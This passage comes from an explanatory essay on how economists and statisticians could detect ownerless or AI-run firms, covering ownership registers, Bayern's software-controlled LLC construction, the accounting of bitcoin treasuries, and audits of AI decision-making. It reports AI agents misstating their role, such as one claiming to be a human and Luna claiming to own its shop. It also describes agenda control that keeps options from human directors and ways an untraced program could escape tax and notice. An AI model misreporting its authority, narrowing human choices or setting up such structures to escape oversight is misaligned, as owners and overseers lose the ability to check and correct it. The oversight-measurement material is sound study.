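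The 20% of British companies with no identified owner may not account for 20% of profits, because the count gives a dormant company as much weight as a supermarket chain. Among the listed companies that Aminadav and Papaioannou studied, the untraced share fell from about 15% to 3.6% when they weighted firms by value, and the British share could fall similarly. In American partnerships, as described in the previous section, 11% of income went to partners the researchers couldn't identify. These figures come from different countries, years and kinds of business, so they can't be combined into a single estimate, but the unidentified share is clearly much larger than any plausible share of AI-run firms today.

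Even where the register gives a name, it may be the wrong one. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) counted about 50,000 companies that named a foreign company as the person in control, which the rules generally forbid. It revised the count down from 65,000 after excluding more companies that were probably obeying the law, and it warns against drawing conclusions about any single company without checking by hand. A company secretary commenting on the article said that many foreign parents and their advisers don't know the rule.

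Other companies name a real person who may not own anything. Jofre and Knobel found one person registered as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked that person to an agent that sells ready-made companies. Another company listed 41 people who each supposedly had at least 25% of the votes. An ownerless firm could easily pay someone to register as its owner. In November 2025 Britain began phasing in identity checks for directors and registered owners. These should make invented people rarer, but they don't show whether a registered owner has any claim to the profits.

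Following a chain through the register is difficult even when everyone is honest. A British company may name another British company as its owner, so the reader has to look that one up separately. Jofre and Knobel add that the register lacks structured data on legal shareholders, which makes it hard to connect companies to their owners.

### Owners who prefer not to be found

People hide what they own for many reasons, including tax, lawsuits, sanctions and privacy. They often use a shell company, which has an address and a bank account but no real business. The economists Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen estimated that almost 40% of the world's foreign direct investment goes into such shells. When a shell in Luxembourg owns a factory in Spain, statisticians assign the factory's retained profits to Luxembourg (see the first section). This puts the profits one step further from the accounts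 of the country where the owner lives.

Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger (2021) reassigned securities issued through tax havens to the parent companies behind them. For example, a bond that official statistics record as an investment in the Cayman Islands might have financed a business in China. After these corrections, rich countries had invested far more in companies from large emerging economies than the official figures suggested. The method helps identify which company received the money, but it doesn't identify the people who own that company, so they would still have to be traced.

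*Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* distinguishes conduits, the countries that ownership chains pass through, from sinks, where the chains end. Chains usually end in a sink because the records stop there. Suppose a data-center operator retains all its profits and belongs to a Cayman company with no published shareholders. The accounts, the investment and the public ownership records would be the same whether a family owned the Cayman company or nobody did.

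The law decides who can look further, and recent changes have mostly reduced public access:

- **European Union:** In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and academics, and set July 2026 as the deadline for countries to write these access rules into their own laws.
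- **United States:** In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners under a law that Congress had passed four years earlier. That register was never going to be public, but investigators could have used it.

The American exemption is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI-run firms, because many of the leading AI companies and their data centers are American. Tax authorities and banks still collect some ownership information, but a researcher can't normally see it.

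### Foundations and trusts

Some ownership chains don't lead to any person, even when the records are complete. The best-known examples end in Denmark's industrial foundations, each of which owns a large part of a business, has no shareholders or members, and follows a charter written by its founder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. A board of people runs the foundation, which spends much of what it earns on medical research.

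A Dutch foundation owns all of Ingka Group, which operates most IKEA stores, so no individual holds any of its shares. Ingka says it reinvests 85% of its net income, a very high retention rate, and pays the other 15% to the foundation. It differs from the AI-controlled companies people fear only in that humans manage it and the foundation spends money on charity.

A trust can have the same effect. Most trusts hold property for named people, but a purpose trust holds it for a goal. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust, and the other 98% to a nonprofit that fights climate change. Banks use trusts more routinely to create "orphan" companies, which can hold loans or other assets without belonging to the bank. A trustee holds the company's shares for a charity or a purpose. The company is designed to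 make almost no profit, but tracing its shares would lead to no individual with a meaningful claim.

Two leading AI companies also give important control rights to a body that nobody owns, while cash-flow rights go mainly to investors. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Most of the claim to future profits belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board, although its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Adding up Anthropic's ordinary shares would not reveal the trust's power.

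None of these arrangements means that AI systems make the decisions. They also don't make the companies ownerless in the sense used here, provided that the foundation or trust really acts for people. A researcher can't tell that from share registers and would need to read the charter, check who can enforce it, and see where the money goes. If Ingka's foundation stopped making grants and returned every payment to the company, the ownership chain would look the same.

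### Six companies among six million

Suppose one British entity in a million were ownerless, or about six in the register, and that none of the six named a person as its owner. About 20% of ordinary entities don't name a person either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Finding that an entity names no person therefore raises the chance that it is ownerless from one in a million to one in 200,000. A team that checked 100 such entities every working day would need 48 years to check them all.

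Ownership loops are a much better place to look. Only 517 of 4.2 million companies were in one in 2021, so if ownerless firms always formed loops, they would be about 8,000 times as likely as a typical company to be in one. A company in a loop would still have only about a 0.8% chance of being ownerless, but the same team could check all 517 in just over a week. The search would miss any ownerless firm that used a foundation, an offshore trust or a paid nominee instead, and a firm trying to avoid attention would have good reason to do so.

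For the rest, investigators could start with the largest companies. If a chain ended in a shell company, they would need the legal power to demand its shareholder list. If it ended in a foundation or trust, ten years of its payment records would probably be more informative than another shareholder list.

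## How would national accounts record a firm or crypto treasury with no owner?

An ownership chain could end at a foundation, which has a charter and a board of people. It could also end at a company whose founder deliberately left it without an owner and put software in charge. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already allows this, and LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) examines how such companies might spread.

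The law treats software as property, so software can't own anything, but a company can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Bayern therefore proposed putting software in control of a company so that the software could use the company's rights. In his example, a program runs a network of vending machines. It pays people in bitcoin to install and restock the machines, and checks that they did the work.

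LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if software makes its decisions without human participation and the software's creator can no longer change it. The founder can choose the company's goals before launch. She could, for instance, program the software to send her the company's spare cash every year, so a company with no owner could still pay a person.

### How a founder could leave a company without an owner

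Bayern's constructions use the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners American law calls members. In the simplest one, the founder writes an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. LoPucki doubts that the statutes Bayern relies on permit this, and cites the lawyer Matthew Scherer's argument that a company can exist without members only briefly. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The construction therefore fails unless the founder can override that rule in the operating agreement.

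The other construction needs two companies:

1. The founder sets up companies A and B, with identical operating agreements that put the software in control.
2. She makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. She withdraws from both.

Each company still has one member, so the rule on memberless companies doesn't apply. LoPucki accepts that this version could work. It has the same structure as the two insurance brokers from the first section, except that software has replaced the human directors.

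A court might look at the pair together and conclude that it has no real members. Even then, the software would keep trading until someone shut down its server or froze its accounts.

LoPucki worries more about whether anyone would notice. A company can register in one place and operate almost anywhere else, and governments that earn money from registrations compete for them by asking few questions. He expected Congress to reject a bill that would have made companies identify the people who control them. Congress later passed such a law, but American companies are now exempt from it, so his concern still applies to them.

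### DAOs and laws against AI personhood

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body that uses programs on a blockchain to manage its rules and funds. It usually issues tokens that let holders vote on how to spend the money. Since 2021 Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs, and since 2024 it has offered another legal form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. These laws give a DAO a legal identity, but they are still written for DAOs that have members.

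An unregistered DAO can still be sued. In 2023 an American federal court entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, after ruling that regulators could sue it as an unincorporated association. If token holders can vote to pay themselves from the treasury, the DAO has owners in practice, even if nobody knows their names. It would then belong in the "owner not found" row of the table in the section on distributional accounts, rather than the row for profit with no owner.

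The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws since 2022 that deny legal personhood to AI. Bayern's two-company construction doesn't depend on AI personhood, however, because the companies are the legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. That would come closer to blocking the construction, but a founder could register the companies elsewhere.

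### Software that nobody can trace

A program might also operate without any company. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. It would keep running even if the record of who owned it disappeared. He also discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which AI agents create further agents that no human asked for. Cowen suggests that nobody owns the new agents.

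Fagan's main worry is tax. Suppose two identical tax-filing services each cost 90 to run, and profits are taxed at 21%. The service with a known owner charges 100, pays 2.10 in tax and keeps 7.90. A service that the tax authority can't trace could charge 97.90 and keep the same amount, so it would gradually win customers. This advantage comes from being untraceable, so an ownerless corporation that filed its tax returns wouldn't have it.

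He proposes to solve the problem with old rules of property law:

| Situation | Who would own the software |
|---|---|
| Someone can trace it to its creator | Generally its creator |
| Nobody can trace it, but it runs on a server that only one person or company uses | That person or company |
| Nobody can trace it, and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers | Whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it |

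Sometimes capturing the software would cost more than the software was worth. Fagan suggests that the government or a charity could then offer a bounty. If a program were worth 40 and breaking into it cost 60, the bounty would have to exceed 20.

The first-taker rule would give people a reason to look for abandoned software, but it could let a stranger take untraceable software from an owner who values her privacy. The first taker could also be another AI-run firm. In Bayern's two-company construction, one of the companies already legally owns the software. The rule therefore seems to fit stray software better than a carefully built ownerless firm.

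A capture would probably not count as income or saving. The IMF's *Crypto Assets Compilation Guide* (2026), a draft manual for statisticians, puts theft and uncompensated seizures in a separate account for changes in the volume of assets. If a person captured a program that held bitcoin worth 40, the bitcoin would presumably move to her balance sheet without changing anyone's saving.

### Would statisticians treat it as a company?

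National accounts assign every transaction to an institutional unit, such as a household, a company or a government body. The UN Statistics Division's *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, a draft of the new standard's rules on units, lists four attributes of such a unit:

- It can own assets in its own right.
- It can make economic decisions for which it is accountable at law.
- It can take on debts and sign contracts.
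- It has a full set of accounts, or someone could meaningfully compile one.

Bayern's pair of companies appears to meet all four conditions. The standard recognizes a legal entity independently of the people who may own or control it, so the lack of an owner doesn't exclude the pair. It also explicitly counts limited liability companies as corporations. Statisticians would therefore have good grounds to count the pair's saving as corporate saving, even though the same chapter assumes that shareholders ultimately control corporations.

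Statisticians might also consider classifying an ownerless firm or treasury as a nonprofit institution, because no outsider has a right to its profits. The UN Statistics Division tells them to look at a body's objectives and functions, since its name may be misleading. By that test, a pair of companies that sells vending-machine snacks for profit looks more like a corporation. The choice wouldn't affect total corporate saving, because national accounts place nonprofits that sell at market prices in the corporate sector.

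A program without a company is harder to classify because it can't be held legally accountable. The general definitions allow at least three plausible readings. Statisticians could include the program in the accounts of the person or company that launched it. They could treat it as a quasi-corporation, a category for unincorporated businesses that behave like companies, although such a business normally belongs to a household or a government. They could also argue that it is a "social entity", since the standard accepts bodies that society recognizes even without legal recognition. This last reading seems more reasonable for a DAO with thousands of users than for a program that nobody knows about.

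Statisticians must also decide which country the unit belongs to. They normally assign a company to the country where it is registered, and if it has hardly any physical presence, they use its place of incorporation. A pair of Wyoming companies that rented servers in Iceland and sold to customers in Brazil would count as American. If the pair ran its own data center in Iceland for a year or more, statisticians would treat the data center as a separate Icelandic unit.

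An unregistered program has no place of incorporation, and it can move to another country's servers in seconds. The IMF has a convention for a similar problem. Statisticians treat the new coins that bitcoin miners receive as a payment from all existing bitcoin holders. They usually can't locate these holders, so they treat them all as foreign. If every country also treated an unregistered program as foreign, none would include its saving.

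### Who has the net worth?

National accounts treat a company's shares as a liability to its shareholders. A company with assets of 40, no debts and shares worth 40 therefore has a net worth of zero, and the 40 is part of its shareholders' wealth. The definitions of units and corporations don't settle how to record the company if nobody holds the shares, but three treatments are plausible.

| Treatment | Company's own net worth | Household wealth | Government wealth |
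|---|---|---|---|
| There are no shareholders, so the company owes them nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Statisticians assign shares they can't place to households | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The state counts as the owner, because ownerless property often passes to it | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first treatment describes the situation best, since no person has a claim to the money. The second resembles what the Federal Reserve already does with leftover shares, but it would completely hide the fact that there is no owner. The third seems premature until the state has taken the property.

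Bayern's two companies do have shares, or membership interests that serve the same purpose, but statisticians couldn't value them. Suppose A owns bitcoin worth 40 and all of B, while B owns all of A and nothing else. Then A must be worth 40 more than B and also exactly as much as B, which is impossible. Statisticians would have to combine the two companies and cancel their interests in each other, leaving one unit with 40 in assets and no outside owner, as in the first row.

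### Why bitcoin counts as a nonfinancial asset

An ownerless firm could keep its money in an ordinary bank, but someone would have to open the account. Software can hold bitcoin by itself, because spending the coins at an address requires only the right private key, a secret code. The choice affects how national accounts record the firm's holdings, because the 2025 standard doesn't treat bitcoin as money.

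A bank deposit is a financial asset because the bank owes it to the depositor. Bitcoin is nobody's debt, so statisticians call it a crypto asset without a corresponding liability. They classify it as a nonproduced nonfinancial asset, a category that also includes land. Stablecoins that an issuer promises to redeem are financial assets.

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Crypto Assets Without Corresponding Liability* presents the arguments statisticians considered about whether bitcoin is a financial asset. In national accounts, every financial asset has a matching liability, except the gold in monetary authorities' reserves. If bitcoin were a financial asset, global financial assets would exceed global liabilities, and statisticians would have to decide whether a coin with no issuer was domestic or foreign. Those who favored classifying bitcoin as nonfinancial also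 pointed out that people used it far more for speculation than for buying things.

The dissenters replied that bitcoin's designers intended it as a medium of exchange. Unlike most nonfinancial assets, which are valuable because someone can use them in production, bitcoin is valuable because people expect others to accept it. The dissenters also objected that classifying bitcoin as nonfinancial turns a purchase made in bitcoin into barter, which changes the net lending of both buyer and seller.

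Others wanted to treat new coins as products of mining, which would have added them to investment and GDP. Statisticians instead chose to treat miners as selling a service, checking transactions, and receiving the coins as payment. This lets the same rule apply to coins issued without mining.

Statisticians may reconsider the decision if such an asset becomes widely accepted as a general medium of exchange, according to the IMF's *The Recording of Crypto Assets in Macroeconomic Statistics*. Sato's *Issues in measuring digital assets based on the 2025 SNA* also identifies points that the standard or its manuals need to explain more fully.

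### A program earns 100 and keeps 40

Suppose an ownerless program earns bitcoin worth 100 in a year by translating documents. It spends 60 on computing and keeps the rest. It has no workers and pays no tax, interest or dividends. Statisticians know about it and treat it as a company.

The full calculation of net lending subtracts both investment and purchases of nonproduced assets such as land. Those purchases usually have little effect on the corporate total, but they are decisive in this case.

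| | Bitcoin as a nonfinancial asset (the 2025 standard) | Bitcoin as a financial asset (the dissenters' view) | Program earns and keeps stablecoins instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Computing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Gross saving** | **40** | **40** | **40** |
| Buildings and equipment bought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonproduced assets acquired | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net lending** | **0** | **40** | **40** |

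The program saves 40 in every case, but under the 2025 standard its net lending is zero. A self-expanding firm also has high saving, no dividends and no net lending, as an earlier section explained. A researcher who relied on those three figures would conclude that the program was reinvesting everything in its own growth, when it was only accumulating coins. She would need to check what it had acquired, which the standard makes easier by giving crypto assets like bitcoin their own category.

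Companies with human managers can produce the same result. The IMF reports that MicroStrategy, a software company known for buying bitcoin, held $23.9 billion of digital assets at the end of 2024, and Tesla held about $1.1 billion. When such a company buys bitcoin with dollars, its net lending falls by the full price, even though it hasn't built anything.

The IMF's draft guide contains two examples that treat coins spent on computing costs differently. In one, a mining company receives 8 coins, spends 2 on electricity and other inputs, and records 6 as acquired. In the other, a company receives 25 coins and spends 18 on its inputs, but still records all 25. If statisticians followed the second example, our program would appear to have acquired 100 worth of bitcoin. Its net lending would be 40 − 100 = −60, which implies borrowing that never took place. The first example is the sensible one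 to follow, and the IMF may correct the other before it publishes the final version.

As with shares, a rise in the price of bitcoin doesn't count as saving. Suppose the program earns nothing the next year, but the price doubles. Its holdings rise from 40 to 80, but its saving is zero. A crypto treasury could therefore become very large without adding anything to corporate saving, even if statisticians knew exactly what it held. A treasury that earned income from its coins would be easier to detect. If it held ether, for example, it could stake the coins, which means locking them up to help validate transactions. The rewards would count as output and, after expenses, add to its saving.

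### If no statistician knows the program exists

Now suppose the program operates in the same country as its customers and its computing supplier, but statisticians have no record of it. The customers are households that pay with bitcoin they already own. The supplier buys no inputs, so its whole revenue of 60 is value added. Statisticians learn about the households' spending and the supplier's sales, and assume the unknown business in between is foreign.

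| | Program recorded as a domestic company | Program unknown and assumed to be foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Program's value added | 40 | – |
| Computing supplier's value added | 60 | 60 |
| **Contribution to GDP** | **100** | **60** |
| **Program's contribution to corporate saving** | **40** | **0** |
| Imports of translation | 0 | 100 |
| Exports of computing | 0 | 60 |
| Bitcoin sold to foreigners, net | 0 | 40 |

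The country seems to import 40 more than it exports, and to cover the difference by selling 40 worth of bitcoin abroad. The accounts balance, so the statisticians have no error to investigate, but the program's 40 of saving is missing from them. If statisticians in the "foreign" country don't know about the program either, the 40 is also missing from the world total.

In practice, statisticians would probably miss some of the payments, and the accounts wouldn't balance. Vietnam, where many people use crypto assets, may be an example. The IMF notes that the unexplained gap in its balance of payments, the record of its transactions with other countries, grew from less than $10 billion before 2022 to an average of $28 billion in 2022–24. IMF staff thought unrecorded crypto transactions might explain part of the increase. If so, ordinary people's use of crypto is already enough to hide a very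 large number of programs like this one.

### What the available data would reveal

Anyone can see how much bitcoin each address holds and every payment made from it. The blockchain doesn't show who controls the address, what kind of unit that is or which country it belongs to. One owner can also have many addresses, so a large payment may only be a transfer between that owner's wallets.

Commercial firms such as Chainalysis try to group the addresses that one owner controls and estimate where the owner is. They may use the country where a crypto exchange is registered, the location of visitors to its website, or the currency in which people pay for their coins. The IMF considers the results useful for spotting trends but not reliable enough to use alone. These methods would have little data on a program that never used an exchange.

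The IMF therefore recommends starting with companies that statisticians can identify, and provides model questionnaires for exchanges, mining companies and stablecoin issuers. Exchanges are particularly helpful because many have to check their customers' identities, but their published accounts aren't detailed enough. Coinbase, a large American exchange, reports the total assets it holds for customers but doesn't break them down by the customers' country or sector. The IMF suggests using the share of Coinbase's custody revenue linked to American clients, about 83%, as a rough guide to where the coins' owners are based.

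Tax data may improve because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has designed a reporting system in which crypto companies give tax authorities their users' identities, transactions and wallet addresses. But privacy rules may keep statisticians from seeing the details, and the system doesn't cover every decentralized platform. A program that held its own private key and dealt directly with its customers could stay outside the system.

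The program would be easier to find if its computing supplier wanted to be paid in dollars, because it would then probably have to sell some bitcoin through an exchange, which might ask for a name. The name could belong to the founder, a paid agent or one of Bayern's companies, and it wouldn't show whether that person or company directs the software.

DAO treasuries are much easier to find, because a DAO usually publishes the addresses where it keeps its funds, but their reported size can be misleading. If a treasury holds $10 million in stablecoins and $90 million of the DAO's own tokens at the current market price, a website might report a treasury of $100 million. The $10 million figure is more useful, because the DAO couldn't sell that many tokens without pushing down the price, and if the tokens are like shares, holding its own gives it no claim on anyone else.

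Statisticians should classify those tokens by the rights they carry. The IMF treats a token that represents a share in a company as equity. A token that gives its holder a vote on the treasury but no claim to profit is harder to classify as equity.

Statisticians could also subtract the bitcoin that known people and companies hold from all the bitcoin in existence. But the remainder would include coins that nobody can spend. When a holder permanently loses a private key, statisticians should remove the coins from the accounts, although they stay visible on the blockchain. If our program crashed and nobody else had its key, its 40 coins would remain at the same address indefinitely. Someone watching the blockchain couldn't distinguish this from a program that was still running but had stopped spending.

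## How could one tell whether people or AI systems direct a firm's capital?

Unlike that secretive crypto program, a listed electricity company publishes accounts. Its shares belong to pension funds and ordinary savers. Suppose an AI system now chooses which power stations the company builds, and the board approves every proposal without studying it. The shareholders still own the profits, as Tom Davidson would expect. So the share register, saving figures and dividends could look the same as when a finance director made the choices.

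Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described an earlier version of this problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They argued that when a large company has many small shareholders, its managers control it rather than its owners. A researcher in 1932 could at least look up the managers' names. Company records help less with AI, because they will still list people even if an AI system makes the decisions. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs*. A researcher would therefore need to know how the company reached its decisions.

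### What someone would have to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They don't specify how to calculate any of these.

One proposal is to report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital. Income from AI is now mostly counted in companies' operating surplus, so statisticians would have to estimate how much of each company's surplus comes from its models and processors. When a company rents its AI, they would have to look in the provider's accounts instead.

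Even a perfect estimate of the value of AI work would be little help in determining who directs a firm's capital. Suppose an electricity company spends $50 million a year on an AI system that answers customers' calls and $100,000 on one that decides how to invest $1 billion. If statisticians valued AI work at its cost, the call system would count 500 times as much as the investment system, although it directs no capital.

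The share of major decisions made by AI systems is a more direct measure, but it depends on how one counts. Suppose AI systems approve 95 projects of $1 million each in a year, and human directors approve five of $100 million each. AI systems made 95% of the decisions but allocated only 16% of the money. The researcher also needs a rule for who "primarily" made a decision. If an AI system drafts a proposal, an engineer changes one number and a committee approves it, the minutes may record only the committee. To apply the rule, the researcher would need company logs of who proposed each project, what changed along the way and who could have refused it.

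To measure unsupervised spending, a company would have to record whether a person or an AI system started each payment and whether a person approved it first. Supervision is hard to define, however. If a manager gives an AI system a card with a $100,000 limit, a person has approved the total but none of the purchases. That may be adequate for a small shop, but with a $10 billion limit the AI system would in effect be setting the capital budget. Companies could separately report spending that a person approved item by item and spending that only had to stay under a limit.

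### Heavy use can also give people more control

A post titled *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. People who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost control in any important sense. Similarly, in investment, a director who has an AI system compare a thousand sites for a power station, and then picks one for her own reasons, may have more control than when her staff could compare only five.

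The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the systems. It also suggests sending human approvers examples they should flag, to test whether they are only rubber-stamping AI decisions.

Planting flawed proposals would help interpret how often people overrule an AI system. Suppose a manager reviews 200 AI proposals and rejects two bad ones. Her rejection rate is 1% whether those were the only bad proposals or there were 20 and she missed 18. Now suppose an auditor secretly adds 20 more proposals, each with a serious flaw, such as a budget for a gas-fired plant that omits the cost of fuel. If the manager catches 18, she is clearly reading the proposals. If she catches none, we can be about 95% confident that she catches fewer than 14% of such flaws.

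The test suits routine approvals better than the largest investments. A board might consider only a dozen big projects a year, so 20 fake proposals would outnumber the real ones. Someone also has to withdraw the fakes before the company spends money on them.

A commenter on the post thought the test would catch many failures, but mainly expected ones that are easy to test for. An approver may notice a problem but stay silent for fear of legal liability, or the organization may respond too slowly. An auditor should therefore check both whether somebody flags the problem and whether the project stops.

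### RAND's model of who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe control more precisely in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research organization. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

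Three proposed measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many people and AI systems they contain. For example, a capital budget might involve two human directors, Ana and Ben, and one AI system. These three can form seven groups, counting each one alone. A simple way to describe the distribution is to count how many of the groups that can approve a project include the AI system.

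| Rule for approving a project | Minimal coalitions | Size | Decisive coalitions that include the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben must both agree, and the AI system only advises | Ana + Ben | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Any two of the three must agree | Ana + Ben, Ana + AI, Ben + AI | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Ana and the AI system must both agree, and Ben only advises | Ana + AI | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The AI system decides alone | AI | 1 | 4 of 4 |

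The smallest group that can approve a project has two members until the AI system decides alone, so tracking only the group's size would give no warning. Who must be in the group changes earlier. Under majority voting, the AI system can't approve anything by itself, and Ana and Ben can outvote it together. When its agreement becomes necessary, it can block every project they want, but Ana can also block every project it wants. People lose their veto only when the AI system decides alone, so only that rule would make this an AI-run firm.

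In the model, the erosion of human agency ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This also describes the data-center founder from the first section, who makes every important decision herself. The structure is the same whether the members are people or machines, so a researcher also needs to know who or what is in the coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose control. Companies can remove people from decisions, or they can give AI systems a vote. The third, agenda control, is harder to see because an AI system decides which options people consider. Suppose the AI system examines 50 possible uses of this year's profit, including a larger dividend, but shows Ana and Ben only three, all of them new power stations. They debate for a week and choose one. They would be in the table's top row, with full control of the budget, although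 they never had the chance to pay the money out.

Planting errors in the proposals wouldn't reveal this either, because all three may be excellent. An auditor could ask for the 47 rejected options, or have a separate team draw up its own lists from the same data. If that team's lists regularly included a dividend and the AI system's never did, the directors would have good reason to ask why.

The formal rules can also overstate human control. If Ben always votes as the AI system recommends, the AI system can pass any proposal under majority voting. The planted-error test can show whether Ben votes independently.

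In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux recommends tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. His team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The RAND piece also recommends testing whether an organization could return decisions to people. Ana and Ben could try this by preparing one year's budget without the AI system. If nobody at the company still knew how to do that, their right to overrule the system would be much less useful.

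### What happened when AI systems ran shops

Some of the most detailed public evidence on AI systems in charge of money comes from very small businesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the startup Andon Labs to put an AI-run vending machine in its San Francisco headquarters. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the machine lost money at first, its AI agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and Anthropic's staff goaded it into steep discounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another such machine into giving away its entire stock.

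In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a corporate credit card and a $100,000 budget. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop and hired two employees, but people helped with the lease and permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and persuaded one of the employees to come in at the last minute.

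bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is about $250 a day. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed to be reminded of its own policy before it acted. In September, an SFGate article relayed by Slashdot described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

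These results are weak evidence about what an AI manager could earn in a more promising business. The founders told reporters they didn't expect the shop to be very profitable, and they want to learn where AI agents fail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has a clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more favorable account in May, about two weeks after the café opened. Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says the approach has no human "decision-makers".

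That description fits the daily running of the San Francisco shop better than the direction of its capital. People decided to open the shop, chose its location and committed $270,000 in rent, well over twice Luna's budget. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and says it will step in when necessary. People therefore still have a veto, and Andon Market isn't an AI-run firm in the sense used here. It also can't fund expansion from its own earnings while it loses money.

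In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna nevertheless claimed to "own and operate" the shop and to make its strategic decisions, with help from a board of advisers at Andon Labs. The ownership claim was wrong, so a researcher shouldn't rely on an AI system's own account of who is in charge.

### Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work

AI systems have a much larger role inside some of the companies that build them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index is based on a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close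 human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude consistently gave itself too much credit, the 26% would be too high, but a constant bias couldn't easily explain such a large increase in six months.

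National accounts count research and development as investment, so the index shows who produces one kind of capital, but not who decides what to produce. A construction firm that builds a factory from a one-page brief would be "leading" in this sense, although its client chose to build the factory. Anthropic's figures on computing power are closer to a capital budget. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. To learn who directs the capital, we would want to know who set that percentage and whether they could have chosen a different one.

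Anthropic also gave figures on oversight. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

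The people who assign the tasks also supervise them, so those 50 cases aren't all of the human oversight. A low blocking rate is hard to interpret, just as it is when a manager rejects two proposals in 200. The agents may rarely do anything wrong, or the monitor may miss most of what they do wrong. Planting errors to see how many the monitor catches could help distinguish these explanations.

METR, an outside group, has since examined a related question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and staff interviews. As Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was a large part of the reason. This supports the view that Claude does a lot of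 useful research, but it doesn't verify the 26%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he also wrote that METR had concluded AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

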